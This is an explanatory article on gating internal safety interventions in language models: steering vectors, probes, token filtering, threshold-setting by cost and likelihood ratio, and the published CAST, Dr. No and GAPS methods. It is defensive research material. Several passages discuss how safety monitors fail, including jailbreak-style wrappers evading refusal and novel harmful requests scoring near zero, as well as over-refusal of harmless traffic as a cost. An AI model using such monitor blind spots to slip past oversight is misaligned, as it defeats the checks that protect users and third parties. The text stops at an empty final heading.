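# When an internal safety intervention in a language model should abstain rather than act

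## What an internal intervention is, and what it means for it to abstain

An internal safety intervention works inside a language model while the model runs, without changing its weights (the parameters set during training). It may change the numbers the model computes on the way to its next token (a word or a piece of one), rule out some candidate tokens, or raise an alarm when the numbers look suspicious.

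Most requests don't need an intervention, and one that acts anyway can spoil a good answer. So developers often attach a gate, a rule that uses a score for each input to determine whether to intervene. The intervention acts when the gate is open and abstains when it is closed, leaving the model unchanged.

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) asked Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, a small chat model, to name two countries that use the euro. When an intervention pushed the model towards refusal on every input, the model replied that it could not provide the information. With a gate that applied this push only to harmful prompts, the model answered the question and still refused to write a story romanticising suicide. When the gate is closed, the model gives the answer it would have given without the intervention, including any mistakes. In this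 case, the first "country" it listed was the European Union.

### Activations, steering vectors and probes

The model in that example has 24 layers. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, or list, of 2,048 numbers. Each layer adds the result of its own computation to the vector it received and passes the sum on. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation at that layer. The representation that passes from layer to layer is usually called the *residual stream* (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token.

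A steering vector is a direction in this space of activations. In the common recipe, which Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, set out, a developer collects examples that show some behaviour and examples that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Lee and colleagues used a similar method for refusal. They combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant reply to make 10,000 contrasting pairs, then took the main direction along which the activations differed.

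During generation, the developer's code adds the vector to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the intervention. If an activation had only two entries, $(2, -1)$, and the vector were $(1, 3)$ with $\lambda = 0.5$, the new activation would be $(2.5, 0.5)$. The remaining layers use this new activation, which changes the probabilities of the next tokens.

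$\lambda$ is hard to choose because too large a value can make the text incoherent and too small a value may do nothing. The effect of a vector at a given strength also varies with context, because it depends on the activation the vector modifies and on what the later layers compute from the result. Using one value of $\lambda$ for all inputs is therefore a compromise at best.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. Developers train it on labelled examples to predict some property of the input, such as harmfulness. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

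A developer can use the same direction both to detect a property and to change it. Hedström and colleagues point out that the weights of a linear probe can serve directly as a steering vector, and that under suitable assumptions the difference of averages above is a special case of this.

### Steering, filtering and blocking

With a gate attached, the steering rule gains one factor. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write it in a general form (with $\lambda$ here for their $\alpha$):

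$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda \, g(h) \, v, \qquad 0 \le g(h) \le 1$$

When $g(h) = 0$, the gate is closed and the activation is unchanged. When $g(h) = 1$, the intervention adds the full vector. Some gates also take values in between.

A developer can also intervene when the model picks its next token, without changing the activations. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, train a classifier to estimate, for each candidate token, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues from that token. They call this probability the token's value. Their method removes every candidate whose value falls below a threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 removes the second, and the other two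 now have probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29. If no candidate falls below the threshold, the filter changes nothing and so abstains at that step. The word "steering" covers both this method and shifting activations, since both change the response while the model is writing it.

A monitor can block a response, but it doesn't determine what the model should have written instead, which is the main thing that steering and filtering add. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that score prompts for signs of cyberattack. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system can run some mitigation instead of simply continuing to generate. Google has put probes of this kind into user-facing versions of Gemini, its language model. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses a linear probe to screen all traffic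 to the model Claude and escalates suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate check.

### The four outcomes of a gate

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all inputs that need intervention, is 0.1%. A probe scores each request, and when the gate opens, a steering vector pushes the model to refuse. Assume for illustration that the gate opens on 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

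| | Gate opens | Gate stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (1,000) | Right to act: 900 | Missed intervention: 100 |
| Harmless request (999,000) | False intervention: 9,990 | Right to abstain: 989,010 |

The false-intervention rate is the share of inputs needing no intervention on which the gate opens, here 1%. The missed-intervention rate is the share of inputs needing intervention on which the gate stays closed, here 10%. These are the gate's false-positive and false-negative rates. Raising the threshold lowers the false-intervention rate and either raises the missed-intervention rate or leaves it unchanged, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

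A false-intervention rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless inputs it was measured on. The probes for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are compatible because the first comes from prompts that are unusually easy to mistake, while the second comes from ordinary use, after a second check has cleared many of the queries that the probe in Anthropic's system flagged.

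"Needing intervention" can be defined by the request or by the response. The table uses the request, so the gate should open whenever the request is harmful. Einbinder and colleagues use the response, and count an intervention as unnecessary whenever the model would have produced something safe without it. Under their definition, a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway needs no intervention. Defining need by the request is simpler, but it counts some openings as successes even though they made no difference to the outcome.

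Opening the gate on the right input doesn't guarantee a good result either. The push may be too weak to change the answer, which Hedström and colleagues call understeering. They use "oversteering" for an unnecessary push, which may do damage.

### Abstaining on one input and abstaining on a whole task

MERA, the method in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, abstains at two levels. It is meant to correct wrong answers, and it uses a probe to predict how large the model's error will be. On a single input, if the predicted error is at or below a threshold, MERA adds nothing to the activation. Otherwise, it adds the smallest shift that brings the predicted error down to the threshold.

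The other level of abstention applies before anyone switches the method on. Hedström and colleagues try ten candidate thresholds on a calibration set (labelled examples kept out of training) and check whether any of them improves the model's accuracy by more than chance could plausibly explain. If none does, the method stays off for every input in that task, which they call global abstention.

A gate stays closed on one input because the score suggests no need to act, while an intervention stays off for a whole task, regardless of the scores, because nobody has shown that acting helps there.

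One of their results shows both a benefit and a drawback of the second kind of caution. They steered a one-billion-parameter Llama model on yes/no questions, using the weights of a probe as a fixed vector, without any calibration. This closed about half of the gap between the model's accuracy and a perfect score when accuracy was measured from the model's prediction at the end of the prompt, but it drove accuracy to zero when measured from the first valid answer in the generated text. When MERA controlled the same vector, accuracy did not change on either measure. The caution gave up a real gain on the first measure and prevented a collapse on the second, so either measure alone would have been very misleading about the vector.

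### An intervention that abstains and a model that declines

Much of the literature on language models uses "abstention" to describe the behavior of the model rather than of an intervention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as the model's refusal to answer a query, either because the model lacks the knowledge or because the answer could do harm. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as withholding a definitive answer when the query cannot be reliably resolved, and notes that current models are still poor at it.

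With refusal steering, the model declines when the intervention acts and is free to answer when the intervention abstains. "Abstain" can be confusing here because it can also describe the model declining. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses a gate that opens wider when the model's activations resemble those on examples where the model should abstain, and the steering then pushes the model to abstain. It is clearer to use "abstain" only for the intervention, and "refuse" or "decline" for the model.

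A third use comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may withhold a prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a classifier that outputs "don't know" when its confidence is too low. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car that detects a situation it cannot handle and alerts the human driver to take over. Abstaining is the cautious choice in this case, provided the driver is able to respond.

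When an intervention abstains, it alerts nobody and the model carries on, so any harmful output reaches the user. Abstaining is therefore only as safe as the model's behaviour without the intervention, and that behaviour can be unsafe. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 models on harmful requests reworded with persuasive framing, jailbreak-style wrappers (text meant to get around safety training) and other changes of surface form. By an automatic count, the models refused 32% of these requests. Reading the activations just before the reply caught 44% at the same false-alarm rate, though part of the difference came from unusually worded refusals that the count had missed.

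That reading also tracked whether each model refused, so a gate built on it will tend to stay closed on the requests that the model would answer. If the gate misses 100 harmful requests in the million-request example, the model will probably refuse a smaller share of them than it usually does.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

Two bodies of statistical work bear on setting a gate's threshold, and both use the word "coverage". For Geifman and El-Yaniv it is the share of inputs on which the classifier commits itself to a prediction. They report, for instance, a guarantee of at most 2% error on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, at almost 60% coverage. The classifier withheld a prediction on the other 40% or so. (An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's top five.)

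Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guaranteed error rates to a model's outputs, returns a set of possible labels for every input instead of abstaining on some. The set tends to grow when the model is unsure. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) defines coverage as the probability that this set contains the correct label. A method could reach 100% coverage by listing every label every time, but its output would be useless.

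Even "selective coverage" is ambiguous where the two fields meet. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses it to mean the share of inputs that the method accepts for prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses it to mean the probability that the prediction set contains the correct label for a selected input. That probability can be far below the average over all inputs.

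"Decided fraction" is a clearer name for the share of inputs on which a classifier gives an answer, and "conformal coverage" is a clearer name for the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. Both differ from the share of inputs on which a gate opens. A gate that opens on 1% of requests and stays closed on the other 99% has a decided fraction of 100%, because staying closed is also a decision. The fraction falls only if the system sets some cases aside as undecided, for example to escalate them.

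A developer with a probe, a steering vector and a stream of requests has to decide for which inputs and tasks there is good enough reason to apply the vector. The developer needs a threshold that keeps the false-intervention rate under a stated limit without letting too many harmful requests through, and some evidence that the answers are better with the vector than without it. The developer also needs a way to detect when the requests have changed so much that the measured rates no longer apply.

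## Weighing a wrong intervention against a missed one

The oldest method for choosing a threshold assigns a loss to each kind of mistake. Chow worked it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for classifiers that may reject an input, which means declining to label it. Rejecting has a fixed loss. Franc, Prusa and Voracek state the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). The classifier should reject an input when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from rejecting.

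Suppose there are two labels, any wrong label has a penalty of 1, and rejecting has a penalty of $c$. To minimize the expected penalty, a classifier should reject when the probability of the positive label is between $c$ and $1 - c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through $c = 0.2$, where the classifier answers "positive" if that probability is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. If $c$ is above 0.5, the classifier never rejects, because choosing the more likely label has an expected penalty of at most 0.5.

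When a gate decides whether to intervene, missing a harmful request usually does far more harm than intervening unnecessarily, so the two errors need different penalties. A closed gate also differs from a rejection in Chow's sense. Chow's rejection carries the same penalty for every input, as it would if a person took over each time, whereas the expected loss from a closed gate rises with the probability that the request is harmful.

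### The break-even probability

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, and $H$ the harm done if the model goes ahead without the intervention. Let $e$ be the chance that opening the gate prevents that harm, and $C$ the cost of opening it on a harmless request. The expected costs are:

$$\text{closed: } pH \qquad\qquad \text{open: } p(1-e)H + (1-p)C$$

The harm that would happen either way, $p(1-e)H$, cancels. Opening is cheaper when $peH > (1-p)C$, or:

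$$p > \frac{C}{C + eH}$$

With $C = 1$, $H = 100$ and $e = 0.8$, the threshold is $1/81$, about 1.2%, so the gate should open even on a request that is almost 99% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an everyday example in which a bank can be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the standard formula for the threshold, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. For the gate, the cost of a false negative is $eH$, because opening it would have prevented only that much harm. A weak intervention therefore needs a higher threshold. If $e$ were 0.1, the gate should open only above 9%. If $e$ were zero, it should never open, which is a reason to leave the intervention off for the whole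 task. $H$ must also account for what the model would do without the intervention. If the model would refuse half of these requests unaided, the expected harm is 50 and the threshold doubles to about 2.4%.

Costs can easily contradict each other. Elkan's example is a published dataset on bank loans that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to turning away a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But turning away either customer has the same effect on the bank's cash, so both refusals should have the same cost. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different starting point than the 5. A developer could make the same mistake with a gate by counting each good answer as a benefit and also counting its loss as a penalty. The safe approach is to score a closed gate as zero, so that opening it gains $eH$ on a harmful request and loses $C$ on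 a harmless one.

### When a second check is available

Chow's third option returns if the system can escalate a request to a slower check. Suppose that this costs $R$ and that the check is always right, so the intervention acts on every harmful request it sees and on no harmless ones. Escalating beats staying closed when the harm it prevents is worth more than the check, $peH > R$. It beats opening straight away when the false interventions it avoids are worth more than the check, $(1-p)C > R$. So escalation is best when:

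$$\frac{R}{eH} < p < 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

With $R = 0.2$ and the other numbers as before, the band runs from 0.25% to 80%. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 1.2%, and almost every doubtful case falls between them. Kramár and colleagues use a two-threshold rule like this for Gemini. They accept the probe's result when its score is extreme and pass the remaining cases to a language model.

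Real checks make mistakes. If the check catches a share $s$ of harmful requests and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the same comparison gives:

$$\frac{R + fC}{seH + fC} < p < \frac{(1-f)C - R}{(1-f)C + (1-s)eH}$$

| Harmful requests the check catches | Harmless requests it flags | Escalate when $p$ is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.25% and 80% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.33% and 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.42% and 7.9% |
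| 50% | 30% | never |

The upper edge of the band falls much faster than the lower edge rises. For a request with a 50% chance of being harmful and a check that is right 95% of the time, escalating saves at most 0.475 in false interventions but allows 2 in harm that opening the gate would have prevented. With these penalties, the band vanishes once $s - f$ drops to about 0.2. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives a more general form, in which rejecting has a separate penalty for each class. This form suits an imperfect check, because escalating a harmful request is riskier than escalating a harmless one.

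Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat, test or wait. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a method by Pauker and Kassirer that leads to the same pair of thresholds, apart from the price of the test. De Rooij and colleagues warn that an expensive or harmful test may not be worth doing for a patient whose probability of disease is only just inside the band. The formulas above include $R$ for this reason.

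### The arithmetic for a million requests

In the running example, 1,000 of the 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the gate opens on 90% of those. The table shows how much the results depend on the false-intervention rate, with $C = 1$, $H = 100$ and $e = 0.8$ as before. "Net saving" is the reduction in total cost compared with having no gate.

| False-intervention rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests steered | Share of openings that are right | Net saving |
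|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 22,050 |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 62,010 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 71,001 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the intervention steers more than 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches, because harmful requests are rare. A better probe score on a balanced test set won't reveal this problem. Limiting the rate also doesn't limit the number of people affected. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, notes that a fixed false-blocking rate produces more false blocks as harmless traffic grows.

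Even the 5% gate is better than no gate with these weights, since each harmful request it catches avoids a loss of 80. But if a false intervention counted as a loss of 1.44 instead of 1, the gate would have no net benefit. Its threshold may also be too low. The requests on which the gate opens are harmful 1.8% of the time on average, which is above the break-even rate of 1.2%, but the rate for the least suspicious of them could be far below break-even. If so, raising the threshold to exclude those requests would reduce the total loss further.

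### The same rule as a likelihood ratio

The calculation so far takes $p$ as given, and $p$ mixes two things: how suspicious the request looks and how common harmful requests are. A likelihood ratio separates them. Let $L$ be how many times more common a given probe score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. By Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = L \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

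The gate should open when the odds on the left exceed $C/eH$, or equivalently when:

$$L > \frac{C}{eH} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

In the running example this is $\frac{1}{80} \times 999$, or about 12.5, so a score has to be at least that many times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones for acting to be better than abstaining. If the base rate doubled to 0.2%, a ratio of about 6.2 would be enough.

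This matters in practice because developers often train probes on sets in which half of the examples are harmful. When the classes are equally common, a ratio of 12.5 to 1 means odds of 12.5 to 1, so a probe with accurate probabilities would break even at an output of about 93%. In real traffic, the same request has a 1.2% chance of being harmful. A developer who applied a 1.2% threshold directly to the probe's output would open the gate on a large number of harmless requests. Elkan proves the general conversion from one base rate to another, which assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless requests has changed but that each kind looks the same as before.

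Comparing a score with 1.2% also requires the score to be a calibrated probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that cost-based thresholds need this, and that scores which only rank the cases are not enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes a simpler remedy, which is to try many thresholds on labelled validation data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. The developer then needs to weight that data to match the base rate in deployment.

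Neither remedy helps much with an input unlike anything in the training data. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model fits poorly, from novelty, where the model has seen nothing similar. A threshold on $p$ deals with ambiguity, but a novel harmful request can score near zero, and the gate then stays closed with no sign that the score is unreliable.

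The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that among all gates with the same false-intervention rate, the one that opens on the highest likelihood ratios misses the fewest harmful requests. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the lemma to selective classification. Its ratio is an input's likelihood among those the classifier gets right, divided by its likelihood among those the classifier gets wrong. Accepting the inputs with the highest ratios gives the lowest error for any given fraction of inputs accepted. Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order works equally well.

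Nobody knows the true ratio, so the scores in use approximate it. One of Heng and Soh's scores measures whether an input's features are closer to training examples that the classifier labelled correctly or to those it labelled incorrectly. A gate could make the same comparison with harmful and harmless examples, but it should not use the classifier's ratio unchanged, because a probe can also be very likely to be right when a request is obviously harmless.

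### Risk against decided fraction

Selective classification usually avoids prices and looks at the whole range of possible thresholds. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective classifier by two numbers: the decided fraction, and the risk, which is the average loss on the inputs it decides. With $g(x) = 1$ when the classifier decides and 0 when it doesn't, and $\ell$ for the loss:

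$$\text{decided fraction} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Moving the threshold traces a curve from deciding every input, at the classifier's ordinary error rate, to making no errors, possibly because the classifier decides nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for linear classifiers, such as linear probes, any method that guarantees zero error must abstain on every input under some distributions, even when the data is noise-free.

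Results on real data are much better than that. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, that was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to label them all. Withholding the least confident 4% brought the error on the rest down to 4.9%, and withholding 21% brought it to 0.9%. The gains shrank as the network withheld more. By their figures, each 100 extra images withheld removed about 40 errors as the fraction labeled fell from 96% to 93%, but only about 9 as it fell from 85% to 79%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates a general relation that Chow had already found. With the optimal rule, the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, so a stricter classifier gives up more correct answers for each error it avoids.

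The quality of the curve depends on how well the score ranks the inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same network on ImageNet. When the network decided 60% of the inputs, one score left a 10% error rate and the other more than 20%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the gap between a real curve and that of a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. They show that the usual recalibration methods do little to close this gap because they change the scores without reordering them. Calibration therefore helps a developer choose the right threshold, but a gate that confuses harmful and harmless requests needs a score that ranks them better.

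For a gate, this curve leaves out missed interventions, because the risk excludes rejected inputs. Suppose that a gate opens only on the ten most blatant of the 1,000 harmful requests. Its risk is zero because it is right every time it opens, yet it lets through the other 990. A developer should instead plot the missed-intervention rate against the false-intervention rate, which counts both kinds of error. The risk curve is still useful for a system that sends undecided cases to a second check.

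*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studies a setting closer to a gate: systems such as recommenders, where abstaining means falling back on a default ranking. It proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if and only if, at every threshold, the system is no more accurate on average on the cases just below it than on those above. This condition can fail, as it did on film ratings split by date. With confidence based on the number of past ratings, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. It would be unwise to assume that a stricter gate is more accurate without plotting accuracy against the threshold on held-out data.

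### Who sets the prices

Everything above depends on the ratio of $eH$ to $C$, and nobody measures $H$ directly. With $H = 10$, the break-even probability is 11% and the required likelihood ratio in the running example is 125. With $H = 1{,}000$, they fall to about 0.12% and 1.25, so disagreement about $H$ can matter more than any improvement to the probe. Using a single value of $H$ for all requests is also crude. In Elkan's card-payment example, the cost of approving a fraud is the size of the payment. Similarly, a gate could use one threshold for requests about weapons and another for insults.

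Experience in medicine suggests that people are bad at setting such thresholds by intuition. de Rooij and colleagues found that calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis were around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One likely reason is that physicians felt worse about harm from unneeded treatment than about harm from untreated disease. In a study in Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The physicians weren't necessarily wrong, because the calculation may have left out things they were right to care about.

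The developer of a deployed model usually chooses the values of $C$ and $H$, although users bear most of $C$ and third parties may bear most of $H$. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their probes by minimising a weighted combination of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on harmless requests unrelated to cyberattacks. Because such weights apply to rates, they already include an assumption about the base rate. If a developer weighted the false-intervention rate ten times as heavily as the missed-intervention rate, the gate would open only above a likelihood ratio of 10. If one request in a thousand were harmful, this weighting would treat preventing one harmful response as worth about 100 false interventions, close to the 80 assumed here.

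Some developers can't or won't put a number on how bad each error is. Franc and colleagues point out that the harms may be measured in different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv ask what penalty to assign to disengaging a car's autopilot. Developers can instead cap one error rate and minimize the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this in a two-stage system for Claude. They set the second stage's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the first stage, which only escalates, they chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks. Each stage thus limits the error that would do more damage at that stage. An earlier version had refused 0.38% of real traffic, which they say limited its practical use.

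Franc and colleagues prove that for a selective classifier, setting a penalty for rejection, capping the error and fixing the decided fraction all lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on expected loss. The same holds for a gate by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so a developer who caps the rate of false interventions is still implicitly choosing how to weigh them against missed ones. If a cap of 0.1% puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 200 in the running example, the developer is acting as if preventing a harmful response were worth only five false interventions. If that seems too low, the cap is too strict. The relative weight that a cap implies can be calculated with one division, but making the cap hold with a stated confidence, and not merely on the validation data, takes further statistical work.

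## What the gate reads and how it responds

A gate computes a score from the model's activations and compares it with a threshold. Its developer has to choose which activations the gate reads, when it reads them, and whether it switches the intervention fully on or turns it up by degrees. Three published methods differ in these choices, and a few experiments have tested whether such gates intervene on the right inputs.

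### CAST: a switch set by the prompt

Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST) uses one vector to push the model towards refusal and a second, the condition vector $c$, to decide whether to push. To build a condition vector for harmfulness, they generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each of the 4,050 prompts with a random everyday instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the main direction along which these averages varied.

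The gate's score measures how closely an activation $h$ lines up with its own projection onto $c$, which is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h), \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\, c$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $c = (1, 0)$, the projection is $(3, 0)$ and the score is 0.6. An activation of $(-3, 4)$ would also score 0.6, because this formula gives the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a function that squashes large values.)

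The gate opens when the score falls on one side of a threshold. A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and side on the training prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1, which combines the share of openings that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. For Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, the best combination was layer 7 with a gate that opens when the score is below 0.048. A developer who assumed that higher scores meant more harmful prompts would have made this gate open on the wrong side of the threshold.

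Once the condition is met, the refusal vector acts on every later step of generation. The experiments use the gate to sort prompts, although the method also allows generated text to trigger it. Lee and colleagues tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had kept out of training:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
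| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without any steering. CAST's results are good for a method that doesn't change the weights and takes about an hour to set up. But refusal rates don't measure exactly how often the gate opened, because a model may refuse with the gate closed, or answer with it open if the steering is too weak. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions from the same collection that supplied the training examples. Other harmless inputs can be harder, and CAST can fail on mathematics.

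CAST chooses its threshold by F1, which can favor the worse gate when harmful requests are rare. Suppose gate A opens on 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, while gate B opens on 95% and 5%. On a training set with equal numbers of each, gate B has the higher F1, 0.95 against 0.94. But in the million-request example, gate B steers 49,950 harmless requests and gate A steers 9,990. With the weights used earlier, gate B's net benefit is 26,050 and gate A's is 62,010. A developer can keep the rest of CAST and choose the threshold that gives the highest net benefit at the real base rate.

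CAST also makes it easy to use several gates at once. Lee and colleagues built separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, each with its own threshold, and combined them with a logical "or". Reversing the threshold comparison makes a gate open on everything outside a category, so that a health assistant, for example, refuses all other topics. This worked better for categories that are far from the others in meaning. In tests, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did.

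### *Dr. No*: a dial set by the prompt

The gate in *Dr. No* controls a push that makes a model decline questions it cannot answer from the image or text provided. It reads the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The gate averages the three features most associated with declining, at the last token of the prompt, to get a score $u$. It then sets the strength of the push with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

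$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u - \tau)/T}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\bar{u}_1 + \bar{u}_0}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{\bar{u}_1 - \bar{u}_0}{4}$$

Here $\bar{u}_1$ is the average score on examples where the model should decline, and $\bar{u}_0$ is the average where it should answer. Calibrating the gate takes only these two averages, because the midpoint $\tau$ is halfway between them and the width $T$ is a quarter of their difference.

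With these choices, an example with the average "should decline" score is two widths above the midpoint and gets 88% of the full push, while one with the average "should answer" score gets 12%. The gate never closes completely. In LLaVA 1.6, one of the two models tested, the best single feature at layer 24 averaged 19.87 on the first group and 4.53 on the second. A gate using only that feature would still apply 4% of the push when the feature was zero, its lowest possible value.

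On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, steering with this gate raised LLaVA's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered it on the answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. This trade-off was slightly better than that of any of the methods that reject an answer afterwards because the model seems unsure. Steering still lost about one in six of the correct answers to answerable questions, so the gate applied a harmful amount of steering to many of these questions.

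The training examples may be part of the reason. The features for declining came only from unanswerable questions that the unsteered model had already declined correctly. This ties the features to the model's actual behavior, but the gate learned from cases that needed no intervention. It should open on unanswerable questions that the model is about to answer, and those may look different inside the model.

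### GAPS: a decision for each number at each step

CAST and *Dr. No* apply the same vector to the whole activation. GAPS, the method by Fereidouni and colleagues, decides separately for each number in it. From labelled examples, the method estimates the mean and variance of each number under the undesired behaviour (such as toxic text) and under the desired one, and treats both as bell curves. At each step of generation it computes the probability that the current value $x$ came from the undesired curve:

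$$p(\text{undesired} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{undesired})}{p(x \mid \text{undesired}) + p(x \mid \text{desired})}$$

It shifts only the numbers for which this value exceeds one half. A second filter, fixed in advance, leaves out numbers that barely differ between the two groups. Both filters are added to an ordinary gate, which still determines whether to steer at all.

The formula assumes that the two behaviours are equally common, as does training a probe on a balanced set. Suppose a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. With equal priors, GAPS shifts the number whenever it is above 1. If only 0.1% of text were toxic, accounting for that would raise the cutoff to about 4.5, and a single number would almost never trigger the filter.

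The ordinary gate makes the assumption of equal priors less unrealistic, because the inputs that pass it are more often harmful. In the running example, 8.3% of the inputs that pass the gate are harmful, and the cutoff for inputs that pass would be about 2.2. Equal priors would still cause too many shifts, though unnecessarily shifting one number should do less damage than shifting all of them. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who expects mostly benign text could use a lower prior, but they leave the choice of prior for later work.

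They tested GAPS with two ordinary gates: CAST's switch, and DSAS, which multiplies the vector by a probe's output and so acts as a dial. The models continued prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, and a classifier labelled the results. For each method, the table gives the lowest share of toxic continuations at any steering strength that kept the loss of general ability within a fixed budget:

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
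|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The budget allowed perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) to rise by at most 5%, and the probability the model gave to correct answers on a knowledge test to drop by at most 3%. Each figure is the best result from several strengths, so it is probably slightly too favorable, but the improvement from GAPS is large in every pairing.

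A simpler filter shifts a number whenever its value is typical of undesired text, even if the value is just as typical of desired text. This filter did worse than the posterior rule in all eight combinations of model, gate and task. That is expected from the likelihood-ratio argument, because a score that describes only harmful inputs can't separate them from harmless inputs that look similar.

### Switch or dial

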